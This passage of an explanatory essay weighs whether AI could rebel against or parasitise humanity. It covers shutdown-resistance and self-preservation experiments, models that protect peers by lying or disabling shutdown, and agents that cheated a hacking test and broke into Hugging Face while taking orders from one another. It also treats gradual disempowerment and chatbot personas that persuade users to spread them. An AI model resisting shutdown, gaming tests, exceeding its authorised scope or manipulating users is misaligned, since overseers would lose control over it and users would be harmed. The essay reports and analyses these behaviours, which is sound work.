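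The argument is strongest for goals that an AI can always achieve more fully with more resources. A system whose goal was to prove one theorem and then stop would have much less reason to take over the world. Yudkowsky's warning against generalising over all possible minds also applies here, so his forecast depends on a claim about which goals people are likely to produce with the methods they use. He says little about those methods in the 2008 chapter. He compares early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, and Allen remarked that advice against relying on the standard method of training them was "hardly news". Developers have since used that method to train today's leading AI systems. But Yudkowsky did foresee that people might build a powerful AI by accumulating techniques that worked, without understanding how the result worked.

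### Why the citation misdescribes him

Yudkowsky's chapter uses a war between robots and people as an example of how not to think about superintelligence. He lists three kinds of unreliable metaphor, which compare an AI to a human genius, a civilisation from the future or a different species. People who use the genius metaphor imagine several AIs as a hostile tribe that fights the human tribe. He says this makes a good story because the enemy is strong enough to be frightening but weak enough to lose in the end, whereas a fight as uneven as Goliath against a fruit fly would not be exciting.

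Yudkowsky thinks the closest comparison is with another species, since a wolf cannot understand what a gun is or how anyone could make one. On this view, people would have no uprising to put down, because they would have lost before they understood what was happening.

Citing Yudkowsky as predicting a robot rebellion therefore misrepresents him. He argues against predicting that machines will be angry at their masters. Pearce evidently knew this, because he writes in another essay that Yudkowsky's institute is not concerned with a robot rebellion.

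The citation is fairer for the claim that technological evolution will supersede biological evolution. The chapter considers whether people could raise their own intelligence before they face the problem of AI. Yudkowsky doubts that this could happen in time. He argues that brains did not evolve to be modified, that small changes in their chemistry can cause mental illness, and that scanning a brain into a computer and improving it would take more computing power and probably more knowledge than building an AI. He compares the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft. He is not certain, and says he would be pleased to be wrong. His real disagreement with Pearce is about which technology will come first.

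### Evolution as an analogy for training

The 2025 book brings evolution back into the argument in a different role. Developers do not write an AI model's goals by hand. They use gradient descent, a method of adjusting the model's weights. A program scores the model's output by its error, L, and calculates how L would change if each weight, w, were slightly larger. It then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

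new w = old w − η × (change in L per unit of w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After a vast number of steps the model does well on its training tasks, but nobody has chosen what it will want, if it wants anything, when circumstances change.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which "scored" our ancestors by how many descendants they left. It produced people who want sex, sweet food and company, because those desires led to surviving children at the time, rather than people who care above all about leaving descendants. When people became clever enough to invent contraceptives, many satisfied their desire for sex without having children. Yudkowsky made the same point in an older essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his early writing. He imagines a fairy who cares only about copies of genes, and asks why she gave people brains that do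 not check whether sex will lead to reproduction before they enjoy it.

In the same way, training might give an AI desires that produce good scores during training but different results once the AI is more capable. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also in the supplement, guesses that current models are acquiring strange impulses somewhat like a squirrel's instincts, and that a superintelligence might inherit a confused collection of them. It compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer designing a machine from first principles.

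This claim is separate from Hendrycks's forecast that AI systems will themselves evolve, which requires a population in which some variants spread faster than others. Even if Boudry and Friederich are right to reject that forecast, a single model that has no rivals and never copies itself could still come out of training with the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only one training process whose results don't perfectly match its scoring rule.

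### Whether training resembles natural selection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues against the comparison. "Sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a sudden gain in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Pope points out that the animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning, and that nearly all of this learning is lost when they die. Only a slight change in the mix of genes passes to the next generation. Humans escaped this limit when they began to use language and culture to pass on what they had learned, which explains why their abilities grew so suddenly. AI training already keeps what the model learns at each step, so AI has no comparable source of sudden gains.

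This is a strong objection to using human history as evidence for an abrupt jump. A jump could still happen for another reason, such as AI systems taking over AI research, and a model that improves slowly might still have the wrong goals.

Critics also say that evolution had much cruder control over us than developers have over AI. Genes influence our tastes indirectly, by building a brain that learns and a set of rewards, and a child comes to like ice cream by eating it. Gradient descent adjusts the finished mind directly, so developers can reward and discourage particular behaviour. Natural selection could not prepare our ancestors for contraceptives that did not exist, but a developer who sees a model misbehave in a new situation can train it on that situation the next day. Selective breeding may be a better comparison, since a breeder keeps the same aim in mind and watches the results.

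But developers, like breeders, are limited to what they can observe. If two sets of goals lead to the same behaviour in every training example, developers cannot use the scores to tell them apart. And they can correct a failure only while it is small and the model cannot prevent the correction. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008 when he distinguished the period when programmers are smarter than their AI from the period when they are not.

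In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from natural selection and argue that some of the differences make matters worse. Love and friendship evolved in people who lived in small groups and needed one another to survive and raise children. AI models solve artificial problems and imitate human writing, and they don't have to find mates or keep allies. If human kindness depended on the conditions of our evolution, a process without those conditions is less likely to produce it.

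Neither side can settle the matter by comparing natural selection and AI training in general terms. People are a single example of what natural selection does to a highly intelligent species, and a mixed one. We use contraceptives, but most people still love their children and want them to live. The analogy shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. Researchers have to study AI itself to find out how far its goals will depart from what its trainers wanted.

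### Human concepts and values from text

AI's imitation of human writing also supports an objection to Yudkowsky's argument. In 2008 he could treat an AI as a mind with no human content except what programmers managed to put there. Today's models learn from an immense amount of text that people wrote about what they want, regret and forbid, and can explain why a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces would be a terrible way to make people happy. Developers therefore no longer have to define happiness from photographs of faces, and can train a model to follow concepts it has already learned.

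Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this in his reply to the objection that an AI would know what its makers meant. He argued that the program is the AI itself, not a set of instructions that the AI reads and can send back for correction, and that the AI will act on a mistaken goal even if it understands that the goal was a mistake. People are in the same position with evolution, since a biologist can know exactly what natural selection favoured and still use contraception.

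That reply shows that knowing is different from caring, but not that training fails to connect them. The text that teaches a model what honesty means also contains many examples of people acting honestly, and developers later reward honest answers. It would be surprising if none of this affected the model's aims. But it is hard to tell a model that values honesty from one that has learned when dishonesty gets caught, since both behave well under observation. AI agents have sometimes acted against their operators' wishes, which shows that good behaviour in training does not always carry over to new situations.

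Training on human text can also bring back some of the behavior that Yudkowsky excluded as anthropomorphic. Human writing is full of grudges, slave revolts and stories about robots that turn on their makers. A model that imitates people could act out a grudge without feeling one, just as it can write a convincing angry letter. Yudkowsky is still right that intelligence does not imply resentment, but this gives less assurance about a machine that has learned from resentful people.

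### Whether cooperation would pay better than conquest

Others accept that an AI might have goals of its own and want power, but deny that it would destroy us. They point out that species with different aims seldom exterminate one another. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and catch rodents more easily there. People could wipe out bees but need them for pollination. We mostly swim away from jellyfish and hardly think about plankton. An AI might find people useful, avoid them or ignore them.

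Counting the species we leave alone, such as plankton, is a poor way to estimate the risk. We leave plankton alone mainly because we have no better use for the water they live in. Where people wanted the land, as in many rainforests, their indifference did not protect the animals living there. Yudkowsky has this kind of case in mind.

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a related objection from human history: technology has gone well for us so far. In a reply published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky agrees that it has, apart from some lucky escapes, such as when the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve the firing of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. But if astronomers saw a giant asteroid heading for Earth, he says, nobody would expect rising living standards to stop it. This answers Caplan's objection, because a good record cannot outweigh a sound prediction of disaster, but it does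 not show that the prediction about AI is sound. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from laws they have tested many times, while nobody has comparable laws for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

The best argument for cooperation is that war destroys valuable things, the weaker side can do a great deal of damage, and time spent fighting could be spent finding new resources. Greater ability would help an AI defeat people, but it would also help it trade with them or get what it needs elsewhere. So we cannot assume that a more capable AI would be more likely to attack.

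Whether an AI does better by trading with people or fighting them depends on its chance of winning and how much it would lose in the fight. Suppose there are 100 units of some resource. The AI can have 50 of them without a fight and gain the equivalent of 10 more by trading, which makes 60. If it fights, it has a 70% chance of getting all 100 but loses 20 either way, so it can expect 70 − 20 = 50, which is less than it gets by trading. If its chance of winning rises to 99% and its loss from fighting falls to 5, it can expect 99 − 5 = 94, and it does better to fight.

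The case for cooperation is right that a more capable AI could avoid people more easily, as well as defeat them more easily. But greater ability does not make what people own any less useful to the AI, and it probably leaves people with less to offer in trade. A very capable AI that could obtain far more in space might not think Earth worth a hard fight, but it would still have a reason to take Earth if doing so required almost no effort. People would then depend on the AI caring about them at least slightly.

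An AI that is weaker than humanity has good reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so people could not tell from years of profitable cooperation what it would do once it no longer needed them.

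## What counts as a rebellion, and whether AI has rebelled

A rebel has to be subordinate, know it, and act in order to end that condition. By this definition, Yudkowsky's machine that makes smiling faces would resist people without rebelling. An invading army does not rebel, because it was never under the command of the people it attacks. A horse that throws its rider ends the ride, but it probably doesn't know that anyone owns it. A clerk who steals from the till knowingly disobeys his employer, but he wants the money and hopes to keep the job. "Knowing" need only mean that the agent has the information and acts on it, so a machine could rebel without feeling anything.

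### Čapek's robots

The model case of rebellion is *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that gave English the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and a factory on an island sells them as cheap workers. They know that they are servants. One of them, Radius, says he wants no master and would like to be the master of people. The robots then call on all the robots of the world to kill mankind, but spare one man because he works with his hands as they do.

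Some robots had earlier thrown down whatever they were holding and ground their teeth. The managers thought this was a fault, something like epilepsy, and scrapped them. Helena, a visitor who pitied the robots, took it for the beginning of a soul. People who study real AI systems also have difficulty deciding between different explanations of the same behaviour.

Čapek also gives the robots a reason for their resentment, which Yudkowsky found missing from stories of robot revolt. One of the factory's scientists had altered some of the robots to make them more like people.

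### Harm without rebellion

Machines can do great harm without rebelling. A factory robot that crushes a worker because a sensor failed has malfunctioned. A drone that kills on its owner's orders is obeying, so the responsibility lies with the owner. A machine that pursues its goal without regard for people may not be under anyone's command.

A takeover that serves some other goal is harder to distinguish from rebellion. Suppose a servant locks his master in the cellar so that he can steal the silver. He knows he is a servant, and he has temporarily ended his master's control, but he is a thief rather than a rebel, because he would have just taken the silver if his master had been out. Human revolts often mix the two motives, since many began over bread or taxes and then turned against the ruler.

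The distinction affects how people could respond. A rebel who gets his freedom no longer has a reason to fight, but freeing a machine whose goal is to fill the galaxy with smiling faces would only remove an obstacle to that goal.

### Warwick's prediction

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who built small robots, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a machine takeover was all but inevitable once machines became more intelligent than people, and that people would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot". He expected companies to automate to save money, and armies to give their weapons more independence because rival armies were doing so. The machines would not need to want power at the start, because once they could modify themselves, those that happened to develop a "will to survive" would be harder to switch off, so more of them would remain.

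Hendrycks made much the same argument 26 years later, and Boudry and Friederich's reply about domestication applies to both arguments. Wanting to survive is also different from wanting freedom. A mouse that avoids traps wants to live, but it is not rebelling against the people who set them.

The publisher's blurb for the book promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which did not happen. John Durant, who reviewed it for the *New Statesman*, objected to a passage in which the chess computer Deep Blue lets Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing that it was the better player. Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, thought that people could use other machines to put down any that rebelled, which depends on those other machines obeying them.

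### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers can look for a will to survive by telling a model it is about to be switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

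An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment from 2025 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that would shut it down, so a run in which it first tried to save its answers counted as non-compliant.

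| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. If it were trying to survive, it would presumably have resisted then too. In the runs where it failed to comply despite a warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or at least saving its work. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

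The DeepMind team concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them. A commenter objected that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish a task is already reasoning in the way people fear, and that the same reasoning applies to nearly any task. Clear instructions can fix one case, the commenter argued, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. A reply from the team's side distinguished staying on to finish one assigned task from a general tendency to stay on, and said the experiment gives no evidence of a general tendency.

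The results fit both views, and neither view makes the model a rebel. A model that stays on to finish the user's maths problems puts one of the user's instructions ahead of another. The commenter is right that this could still be dangerous in a system with wide powers and a badly chosen task. A thousand runs without a failure show only that the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%.

Thorstad adds that no model in Schlatter's study could do serious harm by staying on, and that the resistance to shutdown came largely from Grok 4. He also questions the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. A machine may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, staying on against their orders would defeat that goal.

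Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, studied replacement instead. They asked 23 models to judge each of 1,000 proposed software upgrades twice, first as the installed system and then as its proposed successor, with the same test scores both times. An impartial judge would give the same verdict in both roles. Most of the models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of the scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Biased models made up drawbacks to switching when they played the installed system and dismissed them when they played the successor.

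This is a real bias, and a company should not ask an installed AI system whether to replace it. But the "self" these models defended was a role a prompt had just given them, and they argued for the opposite side as soon as the role changed, much as lawyers argue for whichever client they represent. Longer reasoning also reduced the bias, from 76.6% to 33.2% between two versions of one Qwen model.

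*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper on eight leading models, offers a closer parallel to *R.U.R.* The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight sometimes did so anyway, for example by giving false answers or disabling a shutdown, at rates of up to 99%. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the human instinct to save others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either tendency would weaken Medvedev and Aldasheva's hope of using machines against machines. Still, protecting another model is not the same as trying to overthrow the humans in charge.

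### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what its three authors learned in six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

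Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning this. But OpenAI was not using a scorer that read their records, so they could have passed by handing in the answers.

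The agents were subordinate, because OpenAI had set their tasks and could stop them. They also knew they were breaking rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target of the exercise. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope, but added that the task was impossible and that its peers were "doing it".

On this evidence, the agents disobeyed on a large scale but did not rebel, because they were not trying to end their subordination. An agent that fakes its work to get a pass is like a pupil who breaks into the staff room to find the marking scheme. Both are cheating, but they still accept that the examiner decides who passes, whereas a rebel would refuse to take the exam.

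Some of the agents' behaviour comes closer to rebellion. They began to treat the group as an authority. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher after a fellow agent vetoed it on ethical grounds. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Taking orders from one another without telling a human is part of what a revolt requires. But the explanation may be more ordinary, since one researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

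The attack gives little support to Warwick's idea of a will to survive. Several agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others, and some ended their own runs by doing so. Ending a run leaves the model intact, so this was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, but an agent intent on surviving would not have volunteered. The agents also seldom wrote about hiding from people, though they often wrote about getting past automated checks.

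These findings have limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other agents, to read the enormous records, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

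One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It could be that without being a rebellion. The agents broke into a company's private databases for the sake of a test result, and agents pursuing something more valuable could do worse without wanting to be free.

### Losing power while the machines obey

In Čapek's play, people have stopped having children before the revolt begins, because robots do all the work and nobody needs people any more. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future in a similar way without any revolt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

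Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. They think this need matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their labour. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, a smaller share of income goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share going to wages falls from 60% to 12%, total wages double from 60 to 120, but workers lose most of their economic influence. If the share falls to 3%, total wages drop to 30, and people may be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI companies can pay more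 for them.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even as its human followers decline.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Their need for educated workers gives them a reason to pay for schools, and they have to consider that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its police and army would be free of both constraints. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

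The main objection is that people would notice all this and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the remedies can make people more dependent. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies would also spend part of their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians. The warning could come late, since in one simple model wages rise at first and collapse only when automation is nearly complete.

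The reply shows that voters could fail, but not that they probably would. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil because it already had strong institutions. Countries that secure people's incomes and rights while labour is still valuable might do equally well, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and army.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that forecasts of this kind also assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing unrest or leaving companies short of customers. And as long as each machine obeys its owner, the owners still give the orders. The argument is therefore more convincing about most people losing power than about everyone losing it. The owners would lose it too only if competition pushed them into handing over decisions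 they could no longer check.

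## Whether AI resembles a parasite in a host

People can lose their place in the world to machines that obey orders, so Pearce's other image, the parasite that swallows its host, could still apply without a rebellion. A parasite feeds on another organism and harms it, whatever the parasite knows or wants.

### Parasites, partners and parasitoids

In 1879, the German botanist Anton de Bary defined "symbiosis" broadly enough to include parasites. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, report that some biologists soon narrowed the word to mutualism, but most textbooks have since returned to de Bary's meaning. They describe symbiosis as a continuum from antagonism to cooperation.

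Biologists place an association on that continuum by asking whether each partner gains, loses or is unaffected. Gut bacteria are mutualists, because they feed on our meals and help us digest them. In commensalism, one partner gains and the other is barely affected, as when a barnacle lives on a whale's back. The relationship between two species can also move along the continuum. Bacteria that are harmless in the gut can cause a dangerous infection if they get into the blood.

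Most parasites are much smaller than their hosts and need them alive. In an article republished by ScienceAlert, the philosopher of science Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks give the example of the head louse. It feeds only on human blood and soon dies if it falls off, unless it lands on another scalp. If it killed people, it would destroy the only place it can live.

Parasitoids are the main exception. Many wasps lay their eggs inside a living caterpillar, and the larvae eat it from within, often leaving the vital organs until last. They then turn into free-flying adults, so the caterpillar's death doesn't harm them. This is the closest thing in nature to Pearce's image. But the wasps' offspring will need caterpillars too. When caterpillars become scarce, fewer wasps find one, and the caterpillar population usually recovers.

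Boudry is right that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but there are exceptions. A fungus that infects the skin of many amphibian species may have wiped out about 90 of them in the past half-century. It can do this because, unlike a parasite with only one host species, it can survive in frogs that tolerate it while the last members of a more vulnerable species in the same pond die.

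### The host that swallowed its partner

In the most important case of swallowing in the history of life, the host swallowed the smaller partner. Mitochondria, the structures in our cells that release most of the energy in food, descend from free-living bacteria. The American biologist Lynn Margulis championed this theory, and the evidence for it is now overwhelming. More than a billion years ago, one of these bacteria came to live inside an archaeon, a different kind of single-celled organism. Both lineages survived, and their joint descendants include all animals, plants and fungi.

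However, the bacterium's descendants, mitochondria, can no longer live outside the cell. Human mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, while most free-living bacteria have thousands. Many of the missing genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and others disappeared. Genes in the nucleus now encode nearly all the proteins a mitochondrion needs.

Biologists disagree about how the partnership began. The archaeon may have engulfed the bacterium as food and failed to digest it, or the two may have lived side by side and exchanged waste products for a long time before one enclosed the other. Some researchers think the bacterium started as a parasite, which would mean that a parasite became a partner its host could not live without. The event is so old that too little evidence remains to settle the question.

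In *The Next Great Symbiosis* (The Node, 2025), the geneticist Gene Levinson uses this history as a model for people and AI. He calls the original merger a "negotiated partnership" rather than a master-slave relationship. In the new one, people would supply purposes and ethics, and AI would recognise patterns, as a kind of organelle for thinking. Since nobody wants to replace the nucleus with a mitochondrion, he infers that the aim should be to integrate AI with human thought.

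"Negotiated" overstates how equal the partners were, since one side ended up with almost all the genes. Turney (2022), in *Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life*, quotes the biologist Angela Douglas's observation that many symbioses "are not associations of equals" and that one partner often controls many of the other's traits. Turney looked for this in a computer simulation in which patterns on a grid could fuse, mutate and compete to grow. Among 800,000 patterns, the more successful fused ones more often had one part in control and more often consisted of parts that grew better together than alone. In this simulation, then, control by one partner could go along with benefit to both.

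Levinson assumes that people will be the nucleus, but the origin of mitochondria gives no reason to expect this. If machines came to run most of the economy and people did a few tasks inside it, people would be in the position of the mitochondria. Mitochondria far outnumber cells, so their lineage has flourished in numbers, but few people would want a future like theirs.

### How much harm spreads best

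Biologists once thought that parasites gradually evolve to be harmless. A simple model that Roy Anderson and Robert May developed around 1980 shows why they may not. It calculates R0, the average number of new hosts to which one infected host passes a parasite when nobody else has caught it yet:

R0 = β(α) / (μ + α + γ)

Here α is the parasite's virulence, measured as the extra death rate it causes. β is the rate at which an infected host infects others, μ is the host's normal death rate, and γ is the recovery rate. Infections end, by death or recovery, at a total rate of μ + α + γ, so an infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) on average.

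The trade-off comes from writing β as a function of α. A parasite that makes more copies of itself usually infects more hosts but also uses up more of its host. Suppose that β = 3√α and μ + γ = 1, with all rates per year. At α = 1, a host infects three others a year and the infection lasts half a year, so R0 is 1.5. At α = 4, the host infects six a year but the infection lasts only a fifth of a year, so R0 falls to 1.2. At α = 0.25, the infection lasts 0.8 years but spreads to only 1.5 hosts a year, so R0 is again 1.2.

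A parasite that does moderate harm therefore spreads best in this example. If each host can carry only one strain and recovered hosts are immune to all strains, the strain with the highest R0 eventually displaces the others, because it can persist with fewer uninfected hosts.

That result holds only if the parasite has been around long enough for uninfected hosts to become scarce and the host's death stops the parasite from spreading. The table shows what happens to the same parasite without these conditions.

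| Virulence α | R0 | Growth rate early in an epidemic, β − (μ + α + γ) | R0 if the host's death made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 2.25 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 6.0 |

Early in an epidemic, uninfected hosts are plentiful, so the strain that spreads fastest, the one with α = 2.25, gains most. If a dead host spread the parasite as well as a living one, α would drop out of the denominator and R0 would be 3√α, which keeps rising as the parasite becomes more deadly.

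The only harm to the host included in the model is death. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives in crabs, stops its host from breeding, but the crab keeps eating and tends the barnacle's eggs as if they were its own. Sterilising the host does not add to α, so the trade-off does not prevent it. This omission matters because a lineage can die out without anyone being killed, as the human race was beginning to do in Čapek's play before the robots revolted.

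### What the evidence shows

The best-known evidence comes from the myxoma virus, which is carried by mosquitoes and which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control the country's enormous rabbit population. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the most common strains were killing between 70% and 95%. These strains spread better because infected rabbits lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus from their skin. The virus became milder but still killed most of its hosts, and some later strains became more dangerous again as the rabbits evolved resistance.

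Research on chickens suggests that a parasite's deadliest strains can spread more when something keeps the host alive. Vaccines against Marek's disease keep chickens alive but do not stop them from catching and spreading the virus. Andrew Read and colleagues reported in 2015 that the deadliest strains killed unvaccinated birds before they could pass on much virus, while vaccinated birds survived and spread the same strains for weeks.

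Other evidence is less clear. Miguel Acevedo and colleagues reviewed 29 studies in 2019 and found that parasites that multiply faster inside the host generally do more harm and spread more readily. They could not establish whether the gain in spread shrinks as harm increases, and the model predicts that moderate harm is best for the parasite only if it does.

Parasites that survive long outside a host are a particularly difficult case. Bruno Walther and Paul Ewald found in 2004 that germs of the human airways that last longer outside the body, such as the smallpox virus, tend to kill more of the people they infect. But durability alone should not change the level of harm that is best for the parasite. If lasting longer doubles new infections at every α, every R0 in the table's second column doubles and the highest is still at α = 1. Durability favours deadlier strains if they are still spreading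 into new populations, or if the parasite can spread from a corpse. The anthrax bacterium spreads this way, forming spores that can lie in the soil around a dead animal for decades.

### Parasites made of numbers and code

Parasites can also appear without chemistry. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, filled a row of 512 cells in the institute's computer with numbers and wrote rules for copying them. A 5, for example, produced a copy five cells to the right, while a negative number produced one to the left. If the copy landed where a different number had just been, that other number triggered a further copy. When two numbers landed in the same cell, the rules could replace them with a new number.

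Groups of numbers soon formed that could reproduce only together. Barricelli called them symbioorganisms. Parasites also appeared, which were patterns that could copy themselves only beside a host. Ashford and colleagues, who repeated some of these experiments at a workshop in 2026, note that the host sometimes survived and sometimes died. They also report that evolution stopped when one set of rules applied everywhere, and lasted longer when different parts of the row had different rules.

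The ecologist Thomas Ray gave a clearer demonstration with Tierra, a system he described in 1991. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself into free memory. The system changed some instructions at random and, when memory filled up, deleted programs, mostly older ones. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared that had no copying code. They reproduced by finding and running a neighbour's copying code, and they could copy themselves faster because they were shorter.

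The parasites' offspring took up memory that the host's own offspring could have used, though the parasites left the code they borrowed undamaged. When parasites crowded out too many hosts, they ran short of code to borrow and declined as well. Hosts then evolved whose code the parasites could not use. Some later programs captured a parasite's processing time and used it to make more copies of themselves.

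Nobody programmed the parasites in Tierra, so parasitism evidently needs only things that copy themselves and a way for one to use what another has. That makes it reasonable to look for parasites among AI systems. But the hosts and parasites in Tierra were both programs, and every gain for one took memory from the other. People and AI systems can both gain, and they can share an electricity supply for a long time without either crowding out the other.

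### Smartphones

Brown and Brooks make the most careful comparison of an existing technology to a parasite. In a 2025 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, and in the article on ScienceAlert, they argue that smartphones began as mutualists and have partly become parasites. Phones helped people find their way and stay in touch. As people came to rely on them, some of the most popular apps began to serve companies and advertisers better than users, by keeping people scrolling and collecting their data. According to Brown and Brooks, users suffer lost sleep, weaker friendships and mood disorders as a result.

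Brown and Brooks use biology mainly to ask how hosts stop their partners from cheating. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by biting its client, and the client chases it away or stops visiting. To do this, the client must be able to detect the cheating and respond to it. Phone users have trouble with both, because companies do not advertise the features that exploit people, and it's hard to stop using a phone when banks and governments provide their services through it. Brown and Brooks conclude that individuals cannot fix the relationship alone and that governments should restrict addictive features and the sale of personal data. They give Australia's ban on social media for children as an example of collective action.

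One objection is that a phone gains nothing from its owner's attention, while the company that made the app does, so the company looks more like the parasite. Downes (2025) quotes the paper as saying that a phone's activity partly reflects "the goals and desires of the companies that produced it", which suggests that Brown and Brooks would accept this. Their point about policing holds either way, because users still have to notice that they are losing out from the relationship and be free to leave it.

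The harm is harder to establish, because researchers still disagree about how far phones cause poor sleep and low mood and how far unhappy people just use their phones more. The benefits are also large. In *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, an article from her employer, the Australian National University, Brown mentions how phones have helped people with disabilities and diabetes. She advises people to ask who benefits from a particular use of the phone. That is a better question than whether phones in general are parasites, since the same phone can offer both a map and an endless feed of videos.

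The article reports that generative AI is deepening people's reliance on their devices. Brown says it is "really hard to know" whether such tools make people less capable or free their minds for other work. Users can't police their relationship with these tools without knowing which is happening.

### Personas that spread through users

Some AI systems seem closer to a parasite with a life cycle. A persona is the character that a chatbot plays in a conversation. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes personas that persuaded their users to help create more personas like themselves. She read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden surge in early April, usually involving ChatGPT 4o. She suspects that an update to the model on 27 March was the main cause.

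A typical user reported that an AI had "awakened", and then began posting long manifestos the AI had written. Many were about spirals, consciousness and AI rights, and some were openly meant to end up in the training data of future models. Users also shared "seeds", prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that describe one persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona.

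Lopez calls a persona a parasite only when the relationship harms the user. She thinks most of those she found qualify, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but she also says that many were benign and that psychosis was the exception. The outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. Her claim that most were harmful calls for caution because she judged the harm herself from what people had written online. She also mainly found personas whose users posted about them, so she would have missed one that kept a lonely person company and never prompted them to post about it. Her sample therefore probably overrepresents personas that spread.

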